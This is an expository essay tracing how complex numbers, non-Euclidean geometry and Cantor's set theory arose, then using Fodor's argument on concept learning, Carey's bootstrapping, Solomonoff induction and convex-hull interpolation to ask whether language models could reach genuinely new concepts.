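Euclid's geometry rests on five postulates. The fifth is that if a line crosses two others and makes interior angles on one side that add up to less than two right angles, the two lines meet on that side when extended far enough. This is much less obvious than the other four. If the angles add up to only slightly less than two right angles, the lines approach each other very slowly, and a hyperbola approaches its asymptote forever without meeting it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*.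 Given the rest of Euclid's geometry, the fifth postulate is equivalent to the Pythagorean theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024). For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove the fifth postulate from the other four. In the seventeenth century John Wallis derived it from the assumption that figures of the same shape can have different sizes, but that assumption is no easier to prove.

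In 1733 Girolamo Saccheri, an Italian Jesuit, tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by assuming it false and looking for a contradiction. He used a quadrilateral with two equal sides standing at right angles on a base. Its upper two angles must be equal, and in Euclid's geometry they are right angles. Saccheri showed that they cannot be obtuse if lines extend without limit. He then assumed they were acute and proved one theorem after another without reaching a contradiction. Eventually he derived a pair of lines that draw ever closer and share a perpendicular only at infinity, and he rejected this as "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". That objection assumed that straight lines behave as Euclid described. Many of the theorems he had proved were correct theorems of a non-Euclidean geometry, though he did not believe in it.

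In the 1820s Lobachevsky, in Kazan, and János Bolyai, in Hungary, stopped looking for a contradiction in the denial of Euclid's parallel postulate. Lobachevsky developed the geometry that follows from denying it. Bolyai first worked out what holds without assuming the postulate or its denial, and then added each in turn. Gauss had been thinking about similar ideas since the 1790s but published none of this work because he feared a scandal. Tom Rocks Maths' *the hyperbolic universe* (2022) describes how Bolyai heard from Gauss that the ideas were more than thirty years old.

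Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky all started with a line $a$ and the lines through a point $Q$ not on it. In Euclid's geometry exactly one of the lines through $Q$ never meets $a$, but in the new geometry infinitely many never do. Two boundary lines, one on each side, separate the lines that meet $a$ from those that don't. All three mathematicians called these boundary lines the parallels, without knowing of each other's choice. The angle each boundary line makes with the perpendicular from $Q$ to $a$ shrinks as $Q$ moves away from $a$. At one distance this angle is half a right angle, so the two boundary lines are perpendicular to each other, and neither meets $a$.

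The consequences are odd but consistent. The angles of a triangle add up to less than two right angles, and the shortfall is proportional to the triangle's area. Since the shortfall cannot exceed two right angles, there is a limit to a triangle's area. There are no rectangles, and triangles with the same angles are always the same size, so scale models are impossible. Lobachevsky tested whether space has this geometry by adding up the angles of triangles formed by stars, but he got no clear result.

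Lobachevsky also argued that his geometry was consistent. On a sphere of radius $R$, a right-angled triangle with shorter sides $a$ and $b$ and longest side $c$ satisfies $\cos(c/R) = \cos(a/R)\cos(b/R)$. Replacing $R$ with $R\sqrt{-1}$ turns this into the corresponding formula of the new geometry, and the other formulas match in the same way, so a contradiction in one set of formulas should also appear in the other. According to the Stanford entry on geometry, this was apparently the earliest attempt to prove one theory consistent by relying on another. Lobachevsky called his system "imaginary" geometry, and few people paid attention to it before the late 1860s.

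A model inside Euclid's own plane, which Eugenio Beltrami described in 1868 and Felix Klein developed in 1871, changed their minds. The space is the inside of a circle. A "point" is a point inside the circle, and a "line" is a chord without its ends. Given a chord $a$ and a point $Q$ off it, infinitely many chords through $Q$ do not cross $a$. The two that pass through the ends of $a$ are the boundary parallels, because they meet $a$ only on the circle itself, which is not part of the space.

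So far the lines look too short, since Euclid requires that a line can be extended indefinitely. Klein's definition of distance takes care of this. If the chord through $P$ and $Q$ ends at $A$ and $B$, with the four points in the order $A, P, Q, B$, the new distance from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$d(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{AQ \cdot PB}{AP \cdot QB},$$

where the lengths on the right are ordinary ones. The logarithm makes distances along a chord add up. In a circle of radius 1, a point nine tenths of the way from the centre to the rim is at distance 1.47, a point at 0.99 is at 2.65, and a point at 0.999 is at 3.80. Each further nine adds about 1.15, and the rim is infinitely far away. With a matching definition of equal angles, every theorem of Lobachevsky's geometry becomes a theorem about chords in a circle. If Euclid's geometry is consistent, so is the new one, and Saccheri could never have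 found his contradiction.

Logically, then, this case belongs with complex numbers, but people had to accept a new meaning for "straight line" rather than a new symbol. Some philosophers objected that the new geometers had quietly changed the meaning of ordinary words. Others concluded that Immanuel Kant had been wrong to make Euclid's geometry a precondition of experience. According to the Stanford entry on geometry, mathematicians probably would not have cared much either way if the new geometry had not found a place in two larger subjects: the general theory of curved spaces, which Albert Einstein later used for gravity, and projective geometry, which gives each line an extra "ideal" point where it meets its parallels. The entry describes the addition of these points, which is far less famous, as a much deeper revolution than denying Euclid's postulate.

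### Set theory

Before Georg Cantor, most but not all mathematicians were wary of treating infinite collections as finished objects. In a book published in 1851, Bernard Bolzano noticed that the equation $5y = 12x$ pairs every number from 0 to 5 with exactly one number from 0 to 12, but he would not conclude that the two collections are equally numerous. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory* (2007) suggests that he was still too influenced by ideas of measurement, since one interval is plainly longer than the other. In 1871 Richard Dedekind was already calculating with infinite sets of numbers as if each were a single object.

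Cantor came to sets from a problem about waves. A trigonometric series is an infinite sum of sines and cosines,

$$\frac{a_0}{2} + \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (a_n \cos nx + b_n \sin nx).$$

Cantor proved that if two such series have the same sum at every $x$, they must have the same coefficients. Subtracting one from the other reduces this to showing that a series that sums to zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. He then tried to prove the result without requiring the sum to be zero at every $x$. According to Dauben's *Georg Cantor and the Battle for Transfinite Set*, he first allowed a finite number of exceptional points at which nothing is known about the sum. In 1872 he allowed infinitely many, provided that they are spread out in a particular way.

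Cantor needed a new operation to describe how the exceptional points are distributed. A limit point of a set $P$ is a point with other points of $P$ arbitrarily close to it, and the *derived set* $P'$ is the set of all limit points of $P$. If $P$ consists of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14$ and so on, its only limit point is 0. So $P'$ contains just 0, and $P''$, the derived set of $P'$, is empty. His proof takes $P$ to be the set of exceptional points and removes them in layers. The isolated points of $P$ don't affect the result, which leaves only the points of $P'$ to deal with. The same argument removes the isolated points of $P'$, and so on. If some derived set is empty after finitely many steps, the theorem holds.

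For some sets the process doesn't stop after any finite number of steps. Suppose the interval from ½ to 1 contains a set that takes two steps to vanish, the interval from ⅓ to ½ contains one that takes three, the interval from ¼ to ⅓ contains one that takes four, and so on towards 0. After any finite number of steps, some points near 0 remain. Cantor wrote $P^{(\infty)}$ for the points that remain after every finite step. Here only 0 remains, and one more step removes it, so the whole set takes infinitely many steps plus one to vanish.

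At first the $\infty$ was only a label on a derived set. About ten years later Cantor began to treat the labels as numbers. Ferreirós (2007), in *The transfinite ordinals and Cantor's mature theory*, places this step in a period when Cantor's main aim was to prove the continuum hypothesis. In 1883 Cantor published two rules that generate the *transfinite ordinals*: every number has a next one, and every sequence of numbers without a last member has a first number after it. So $\omega$ comes after 0, 1, 2, 3 and the rest, followed by $\omega + 1$, $\omega + 2$, and eventually $\omega + \omega$ and far beyond. The numbers describe kinds of order. The whole numbers in their usual order have type $\omega$, while 2, 3, 4, … followed by 1 has type $\omega + 1$. Most of Cantor's contemporaries thought this was idle speculation.

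Meanwhile Cantor had found that infinite sets come in different sizes. In late 1873 he wrote to Dedekind to ask whether one could pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers. Dedekind replied with a proof that one can pair them off with the algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. A few days later Cantor proved that one cannot do this with the real numbers. His 1874 paper contains both results, and his use of Dedekind's ideas in it damaged their relationship. The paper proves the second result by using a sequence of nested intervals to close in on a real number that any proposed pairing leaves out. The simpler and more famous proof, the diagonal argument, came almost twenty years later.

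Suppose that someone offers a list $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ of all the real numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals. The list might begin

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1 &= 0.\mathbf{1}\,4\,1\,5\ldots \\
r_2 &= 0.7\,\mathbf{5}\,0\,0\ldots \\
r_3 &= 0.3\,3\,\mathbf{3}\,3\ldots \\
r_4 &= 0.4\,1\,4\,\mathbf{2}\ldots
\end{aligned}$$

We can build a new number $d$ from the digits on the diagonal. Its $n$th digit is 6 if the $n$th digit of $r_n$ is 5, and 5 otherwise. Here $d$ begins 0.5655. It differs from $r_1$ in the first digit, from $r_2$ in the second, and so on. Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.4999… and 0.5000…, but these forms end in repeating nines or zeros, and $d$ contains neither digit. So $d$ is a real number between 0 and 1 that is not on the list. The same procedure produces a missing number for any list, including this one with $d$ added, so no list contains all the real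 numbers.

The argument works for any set $S$. Suppose we assign a subset $A_s$ of $S$ to each member $s$. Let $D$ be the set of members that do not belong to their assigned subsets. If $D$ were assigned to some member $d$, then $d$ would belong to $D$ exactly when it did not, which is impossible, so every assignment leaves out a subset. A set therefore always has more subsets than members, and there is no largest infinity.

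Cantor's theorem also led Bertrand Russell to a paradox. He believed in a set of everything, which ought to be as large as a set can be, and was studying why the theorem contradicted this. If $A_s$ is $s$, then $D$ becomes the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and it is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. Ernst Zermelo found the same paradox independently. Gottlob Frege had built a foundation for arithmetic on the principle that every condition determines a set, which the paradox refuted. In 1908 Zermelo published axioms that block the known paradoxes by allowing a condition only to pick out members of a set that one already has.

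Resistance to set theory had begun long before the paradoxes. Leopold Kronecker objected to infinite procedures from 1870, and Karl Weierstrass, whose work Cantor had drawn on, was unwilling to distinguish sizes of infinity even though a proof was available. Émile Borel introduced Cantor's ideas in France in 1898 and then grew steadily more suspicious of them. Set theory won people over mostly because it was useful. At the first International Congress of Mathematicians, in 1897, Jacques Hadamard and Adolf Hurwitz defended it by pointing to its importance for analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits and continuous change.

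Hamilton and Beltrami interpreted complex numbers and non-Euclidean geometry in older theories, but Gödel's second theorem shows that set theory cannot be interpreted in Peano arithmetic. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because it has the set of all whole numbers available and can show that Peano's axioms are true of that set, that logical steps lead from truths only to truths, and that $0 = 1$ is not true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one theory of this sort is interpretable in another exactly when the second proves every theorem of the first that has the form "every whole number passes this mechanical check". The consistency of Peano arithmetic has this form, because it amounts to the claim that no whole number is the code of a proof of $0 = 1$. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this claim, so set theory is not interpretable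 in it.

Most working mathematics needs far less strength than this. The theory ACA₀ is a conservative extension of arithmetic that adds only the sets of numbers one can define by generalising about numbers, not about sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still enough to prove many basic theorems of analysis, including that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. In *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems*, Feferman (1997) conjectured that another conservative extension of arithmetic is enough for all or almost all the mathematics that science uses. He had checked this against standard textbook material and knew of two possible exceptions, both from disputed models in physics. He also granted that stronger concepts may be useful in practice, even where a weaker theory would do.

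Cantor's own discoveries fall at very different points on this scale. The diagonal argument, the idea that surprised people most, needs almost no strength, because anyone who has the list can compute the missing number from it digit by digit. A theorem from the work on derived sets needs much more. It states that every set of real numbers that contains all its limit points splits into a part that one can list and a part that is its own derived set. ACA₀ cannot prove this theorem. The proof requires sets whose definitions generalise over all sets of numbers, though this is still far below full set theory.

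### What the cases share and where they differ

Each case began with an obstacle in ordinary mathematical work. Cardano's formula used quantities that seemed impossible to reach the solution 4, attempts to prove Euclid's parallel postulate kept failing, and Cantor's theorem required a way to describe complicated sets of exceptions. In the first and third cases, people used symbols before they could explain them, much as children recite number words before they can count with them. Bombelli's *più di meno* had rules but no meaning, and Cantor's $\infty$ marked a stage in a process before he treated it as a number. Geometry fits this pattern less well, because Saccheri understood his theorems but took them to be false.

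Near-simultaneous discovery is clearest in geometry. The three discoverers were not fully independent, because Bolyai's father had been a friend of Gauss since their student days, but all three took the same step within a few decades, after two thousand years in which nobody had. That suggests the state of the subject mattered more than any one person's genius. Wessel, Argand and Gauss likewise all arrived at the complex plane. The origin of set theory is more disputed. MacTutor's *A history of set theory* calls the theory the creation of one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that set-theoretic mathematics began with Cantor, and gives Dedekind and Bernhard Riemann much of the credit, though it firmly attributes the proof about the real numbers to Cantor.

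The delays also had different causes. Complex numbers were in use for two and a half centuries before most mathematicians accepted them, and Krasnok concludes that successful use does not by itself make a concept legitimate. Lobachevsky's geometry took about forty years to gain acceptance, mainly because few people read it. Set theory went from the ordinals to Zermelo's axioms in 25 years, but in that time its first general principle turned out to be contradictory.

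The difference that matters most for what a learned system could do is how the inventors could tell they were right. Bombelli had something close to a verifier, since his calculation gave 4 and substituting 4 into the equation confirmed it. A system that tried out rules for manipulating symbols and kept those that led to correct solutions might find his rules in the same way. Lobachevsky had no such check, because even a hundred theorems without a contradiction were only weak evidence that the next would not produce one, and a proof of consistency had to wait for the model in the circle. For Cantor's set theory, a consistency proof from safer assumptions was impossible even in principle.

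### Were the ingredients already there?

Goedecke defended language models by arguing that people, too, get their ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced. The three cases partly support this. Bombelli needed only the rules for multiplying sums that contain roots. Saccheri had written down most of non-Euclidean geometry a century before anyone accepted it. Bolzano had the pairing between infinite sets that Cantor's idea of size depends on.

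Cardano, Saccheri and Bolzano each had the ideas they needed for a new concept but rejected them. Each was unwilling to give up a rule that seemed to be part of what the words meant. Complex numbers required giving up the rule that any two numbers can be compared in size. Non-Euclidean geometry required giving up the rule that a line has exactly one parallel through any point outside it, and set theory the rule that a whole is always larger than its part. Dropping such a rule is an example of what Boden calls transformational creativity. If a model were trained on everything in print in 1733, its training data would include both Saccheri's theorems and his verdict that they were absurd.

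Some ingredients also did not exist at the start. Klein took his formula for distance from projective geometry, using work by Arthur Cayley that was only about a decade old. Hamilton's rule for multiplying pairs was a sensible choice because mathematicians had calculated with imaginary numbers for generations. In both cases, the material that made the new objects respectable accumulated while people were already using them or arguing about them.

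Set theory is the real exception. Its ingredients were present in the everyday sense, since the ideas of a collection, a list and a pairing were familiar, but they were missing in the logical sense. Set theory proves that arithmetic is consistent, and no theory that does this can be reached by deduction from the axioms of arithmetic or by definitions within arithmetic. Somebody had to assume that the infinite sets exist, without any guarantee that the assumption was safe.

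## Whether a learner can acquire a concept it cannot yet express

Cantor could not have deduced the existence of infinite sets from arithmetic, so the idea had to come from somewhere else. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning cannot give anyone more powerful concepts than they started with, which would rule out learning from experience as the source. He defended this in October 1975 at Royaumont, France, at a debate between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky, organised by Massimo Piattelli Palmarini. Piaget held that children inherit only the general functioning of intelligence, which then builds new structures. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) quotes Fodor's description of this view, in which the logic of a child's concepts at each stage is weaker than the logic at the next. Fodor thought that no one could get from one such stage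 to the next by learning.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor's first premise is that learning a concept means forming hypotheses and testing them against experience. A drug or a blow to the head might leave someone with a new concept, but that wouldn't be learning, because the experience would not be evidence for anything. His second premise is that a learner has to state each hypothesis using concepts it already has. If both premises are true, the learner could express the correct hypothesis before the evidence came in, so learning never adds to what a learner can express.

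In a typical experiment on concept learning, people see objects of various sizes and colours, hear which ones are "daxes", and work out that a dax is anything small or red. To consider that hypothesis, they need the concepts "small", "red" and "or". Fodor said that they had learned which of their concepts fits the examples, which he called *belief fixation* rather than concept learning. On his account, a learner cannot learn a *primitive* concept, one that no combination of its other concepts can express, because any hypothesis about that concept would have to contain it. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) compares this to programming in Python, where no program can make the language express something it could not express before.

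Fodor also argued that most everyday concepts are primitive, because attempts to define them in simpler terms had failed. This led to the notorious conclusion that nobody learns the concept of a carburettor. In 1981 he wrote of this position, "I am not convinced myself."

Fodor later decided that he didn't need the extra premise. In *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), the transcript of a Cognitive Science Society symposium, he argued that people cannot learn even concepts that have definitions. To test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, you must be able to think about unmarried men, and then you already have the concept of a bachelor. He added that an unlearned concept need not be innate, because people might acquire it by a process more like imprinting in birds.

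The later version of the argument implies too much. If it were right, anyone who could think about pairs of real numbers and the right rule for multiplying them would already have had complex numbers, and Hamilton's work would have added nothing. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) reject this version and suggest, among other things, that learning can happen while a person is revising an old concept, before the new one exists. The 1975 argument about primitive concepts is harder to answer.

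### The same argument for a Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis it can state and updates these probabilities as data arrive. If $P(h)$ is the probability of hypothesis $h$ before the learner sees data $d$, the probability afterwards is

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

If $P(h)$ is zero, the numerator is zero for any data, so the hypothesis stays at zero forever.

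Suppose a learner has the concepts "small" and "red" but not "or". It gives a probability of 0.5 to "daxes are the red things", 0.5 to "daxes are the small things" and 0 to "daxes are the things that are small or red". It also assumes that one label in ten is wrong. It then sees a large red object and a small blue one, both labelled as daxes. Each of its two hypotheses fits one label but not the other, so each gives the pair of labels a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The "small or red" hypothesis would give them 0.81. But the learner's probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, however many such pairs it sees.

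A learner that gives the third hypothesis a starting probability of 0.001 does much better. Each pair of labels multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by nine, so after four pairs its probability is 87%. Starting from one in a million, it reaches 83% after seven pairs. The learner therefore needs only a few more examples when the starting probability is tiny, but it can never learn the hypothesis if that probability is exactly zero.

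If the learner instead assumed that labels are never wrong, the first pair would be impossible under both of its hypotheses. Bayes' rule would give no answer because its denominator would be zero. This would suggest that a concept was missing but wouldn't help the learner find it.

Rule and Piantadosi think the argument also applies to neural networks, even though these do not keep a list of hypotheses. A network's design determines which functions it can compute with some setting of its weights, and training only selects a setting. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) uses a simple neural example to argue the opposite, that more powerful structures can emerge through self-organisation without anyone combining existing concepts. The two claims are compatible, because a network can form a face detector that nobody specified, but only if its design already allowed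 weights that detect faces.

### Placeholders and children's counting

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey questions whether a learner must understand every part of a hypothesis before using it. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) describes a process she calls *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first acquires a set of symbols that are related to one another but have little other meaning. These placeholders gain meaning as the learner connects them to things it already understands.

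Her main evidence is how children learn to count. Infants can keep track of up to three or four objects and can estimate larger quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. American middle-class children can recite the number words shortly after their second birthday, but at first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They first learn what "one" means and treat the other number words as meaning roughly "some". About seven to nine months later they learn "two", then "three" and then "four".

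Children then notice that each word in the counting list means one more object than the word before, and they extend this to every word they can recite. It takes them about a year and a half to get from reciting the list to understanding how counting represents number. Before this step, a child who doesn't know what "five" means fails several different tasks, such as producing five objects or estimating the size of a set. Children who succeed at one of these tasks succeed at all of them, which suggests a change in the concept rather than a new technique.

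Carey finds the same process in science. Johannes Kepler introduced the term *vis motrix* for whatever the Sun emits that moves the planets, and filled in its properties by analogy with light and magnetism. Bombelli's *più di meno* was a placeholder in much the same sense. Unlike children, who get their placeholders from adults, Kepler and Bombelli had to make up their own.

### Does bootstrapping presuppose what it explains?

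Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object with a story about three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan. Both can count to nine, know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and have worked out that the next word means one more object. Fran then learns to count in the ordinary way, but a parent teaches Jan a circular system in which "none" comes after "nine" and the list starts again. Jan says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven or twenty-one.

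Jan follows the rule about the next word as faithfully as Fran does, but her counting system has only ten numbers, so the rule cannot give Fran the idea of numbers that go on forever. Fran gets that idea from learning how the list of number words continues, which the bootstrapping account assumes without explaining. Children do learn circular lists, such as the days of the week, so the argument holds even though they don't meet circular counting systems.

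Rule and Piantadosi describe a different objection from the philosopher Georges Rey. Rey accepts that bootstrapping increases the expressive power that a child can actually use, but denies that it increases what the child's mind could express in principle. Another of Carey's examples supports this distinction. She says that a child who knows only whole numbers cannot represent one half as a number. Yet pairs of whole numbers can model fractions, so a child who can think about such pairs already has what is needed to represent one half, but does not know how to use it.

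Given these objections, Carey has a plausible account of how people come to use new concepts, but she has not refuted Fodor. Computer models of the process don't refute him either, because they search a formal language whose basic operations already determine what they can learn. Carey's idea has also influenced work on AI. For example, Zeng and colleagues tested whether training on text helps a small language model extend arithmetic to zero.

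### Languages that can express every computation

Fodor's argument matters less if the learner's language is already rich enough. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation if it has the right program and enough time and memory. Programming languages like Python are *universal* in the same sense, and so are some much simpler systems, such as Rule 110, which consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for updating them.

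Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, partly because people can learn universal systems and reason about them. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every concept, so learning could not add to its expressive power. Applied to such a mind, Fodor's conclusion no longer rules out any concept that a computer could represent, although this argument refutes neither of his premises.

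In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a Bayesian learner that uses a universal language. It considers every program and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If $U$ is a universal machine that reads programs bit by bit, the probability of seeing data that begin with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ and the sum counts each program only up to the bit at which it has printed $x$. No computable hypothesis has a weight of zero.

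This learner needs surprisingly little evidence. Suppose a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen typed characters, generates a sequence of zeros and ones. $M$ assigns the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-100}$, however long it is. Each time the learner gives the actual next digit a probability below one half, the probability of the whole sequence falls by more than half. So this can happen fewer than 100 times, and after the last time the learner always favours the correct digit.

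The difficulty is the amount of computation. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and testing a billion of them every second would take 40 trillion years. Each extra bit of program length adds at most one mistake but doubles the number of programs to test. No computer can run Solomonoff's exact method, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general procedure can identify them all.

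The choice of language also matters more in practice than in theory. A program written in one universal language can run in another with a translator attached, so changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to its length. That makes little difference to a learner with unlimited data and time, but a 50-bit translator makes a blind search about a thousand trillion times longer.

Learners can make complex concepts easier to express by adding names to their own language. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot express an idea that needs six. If it names two groups of three symbols, it can express the idea with two names. If all five symbols are names for groups of five, one thought can cover 25 of the original symbols, and another layer of names raises this to 125. Fodor accepted that practical limits like these exist but thought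 they were theoretically uninteresting. However, they determine which concepts any real learner can use. Program-writing systems with library learning overcome them in the same way.

A universal language can even express theories that arithmetic cannot model. A short program can list everything that follows from Zermelo's axioms for set theory, so a learner with such a language can consider the theory and explore its consequences. Running the program may not amount to understanding infinite sets. It also doesn't show that the axioms are consistent, but Cantor had no proof that his own set theory was consistent either.

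### What a learner will find in practice

*Nativism, rationalism and empiricism* (2014) reports that Chomsky, in the debate with Piaget, said one should see why a tautology matters as well as recognise it. Fodor's argument matters a lot for a system with a narrow language. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines to data will never fit a curve. For a learner with a universal language, the argument rules out only what no program can compute.

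Rule and Piantadosi compare two word processors to show that knowing what a learner can express reveals little about what it will find. The text of *The Hobbit* contains roughly 587,000 bits of information, and someone with an ordinary keyboard has to supply nearly all of it. The second program adds a button for each of the nineteen chapters, so the user only has to press the buttons in the right order, which takes about 57 bits. Both programs can express the same texts. Rule and Piantadosi therefore treat having a concept as a matter of degree, measured by how much of the necessary information the learner already has.

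A learner can be worse off on this measure than one that knows nothing if its existing assumptions mislead it, as Saccheri's idea of a straight line misled him. But the measure leaves out how much computation the search takes. Even if a sequence contains enough information to identify a 100-bit program, a learner may never find the program.

Deigan (2021) argues in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo* that a learner that generates hypotheses at random can hit on one it could not have produced on demand. If the learner then names that hypothesis, it can return to it when needed, and has gained a concept by testing hypotheses without circularity. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is similar when it turns a model's rare successes into reliable ones.

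Language models assign every token a probability above zero, apart from rounding and any cut-off that developers impose on unlikely tokens. So a model can in principle write any definition, including one for a concept that nobody has thought of. How often it will do so depends on how probable each token is. A model will write a particular fifty-token definition about once in $10^{15}$ attempts if the tokens have an average probability of one half, and about once in 200 attempts if the average is nine tenths.

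## Whether training data sets a limit on what a model can produce

A language model gives every possible definition some probability but will never write most of them, and many people suspect that definitions of new concepts are among those it never writes. They argue that training fits a model to the distribution of human text, that the model's output stays inside that distribution, and that an ontological leap lies outside it because nobody had written about the new objects before. If all three claims are true, a model could write about numbers, lines and collections forever without adding a new kind of object.

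The first premise describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The other two depend on what "inside" means. If it means having a probability above zero, every definition is inside and the third premise is false. If it means being fairly likely, the third premise is plausible, and the second is roughly true of a single answer. But the second isn't true of a system that samples thousands of answers and keeps the few that pass a check, or of a model that trains on its own rare successes. "Inside" can also have a geometric meaning, which seems to set a sharper limit.

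### Interpolation and the convex hull

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, define a horizon beyond which a language model cannot reliably perform a task. A task is beyond the horizon if it requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the correlations in the data do not encode, or information that appeared after the data ends. On this view, models only interpolate, so they cannot produce paradigm shifts.

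The *convex hull* of some points in a plane is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, a point $x$ is in the hull of the data $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if it is a weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

Predictions inside the convex hull of the training data count as interpolation, and those outside it count as extrapolation. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates this definition in two dimensions, where it fits everyday intuition.

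When each data point consists of many numbers, a new point often falls outside the range of the training data, even if it comes from the same distribution. If we draw 1,000 random numbers and then one more, the new one falls outside the range of the others only 0.2% of the time. But if each data point has 1,000 independent coordinates, the new point stays within the old range on every coordinate only about 14% of the time. Even then, it may fall outside the convex hull of the earlier points, which is smaller than the box those ranges define.

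*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem on how much data it would take to prevent this. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is large, a new point is almost certainly outside the hull unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ data points. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and $6 \times 10^{27}$ for 200. Data that vary in only one way, like points along a wire, don't avoid the problem if the wire bends through all the dimensions.

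New images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when each image is represented by a neural network's internal description instead of its raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network that describes each image by 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of new images from the ImageNet collection were inside the hull. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Image classifiers are still very good at recognising new images, so being outside the hull does not stop a model from getting the right answer.

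The hull is even less useful as a limit for text. Balestriero and colleagues note that each corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, in any number of dimensions. If we record sentences of a given length as zeros and ones that mark which token is in each position, each sentence is also a corner of a cube. No sentence is then an average of different sentences, so every sentence missing from the training data is outside the hull. "My aunt keeps eleven geese in a disused cinema" is probably one of them. By this measure, models routinely leave the hull, so doing so is not an achievement.

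A weaker claim may still be true, that models can go slightly beyond their training data but not far. According to *Over-parameterization* (2022), the extrapolation in image classification is "significant yet limited". But applying this claim to concepts requires a way to measure the distance between them. Counting changed symbols would not work, since Bombelli's rules for square roots of negative numbers were a large conceptual change but fitted into eight lines of verse.

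Kimuya and colleagues don't specify how to turn texts into points. Their evidence comes from an experiment with a circuit in which diodes limit the voltage across a short circuit, so that voltage is no longer proportional to current. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write a program that simulates measurements from this circuit, once using the basic voltages and currents and once using the full laboratory procedure. They compared the simulated measurements with real ones.

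The simulated data were poor. Real voltages and currents come from separate, noisy measurements, so they never satisfy Ohm's law exactly. In the experiment, the typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms. In the data the model produced without the procedure, the mismatch was about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, which is rounding error, because the program had calculated one quantity from the others. With the full procedure, the program kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, so it missed the range in which the diodes matter.

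These are real mistakes, but weak evidence for a limit on concepts. Independent measurement noise is a textbook idea that takes a line or two of code, so leaving it out was bad modelling rather than a failure to go beyond the training data. A physicist without access to a laboratory would also have to guess how a particular sensor behaves. Kimuya and colleagues accept that a model connected to a physical simulator could do better, but would not call it a pure language model. Their horizon therefore does not apply to a model that can run simulations and learn from the results.

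### Deductive and inductive closure

In an exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen about how soon AI will match human intelligence, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that the limit depends on the stage of training. A model trained only on text can at best match what people can write in large quantities. Training on human preferences raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training with a verifier raises it again, because the model can learn from answers that no person wrote or judged.

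Demski calls a higher limit the *deductive closure* of human knowledge, a term he takes from a participant in a live debate. It consists of everything that follows logically from what people already know, including every theorem provable from today's axioms, whether or not anyone has thought of it. But a model that started from the axioms of arithmetic would not find set theory in their deductive closure.

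The *inductive closure* is larger. A system reaches it by generalising from what it knows, working out the consequences, generalising from those, and so on. Cantor's transfinite numbers look more reachable this way, since he generalised from the labels on his derived sets, though he took about ten years to start treating those labels as numbers.

Demski's evidence that models can generalise in this way is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of what models learn from scattered examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 96,000 short documents about 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name. A typical document showed one input and its output, such as 19 and 6, and no document defined a function. The researchers then asked the model what each function computes, without showing it examples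 or letting it reason step by step. It could write correct Python code for most of the simple functions.

The model also did well with functions that are rarer in ordinary text, such as adding 883, and it could work out a function's input from its output. In another test, the researchers trained it on the distances from an unnamed city to known ones, and it named the city correctly 56% of the time. It did worse with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the data switched between two unnamed functions, its answers were poor, though better than chance.

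A model can therefore form an explicit generalisation that is nowhere in its training data, at least in simple cases. But it already had the concepts of Python, division and Paris, and it identified which existing concept fitted the examples. Fodor called this belief fixation. The experiment suggests that models can take the first few steps towards the inductive closure, but leaves open whether further steps would ever produce a concept like Cantor's.

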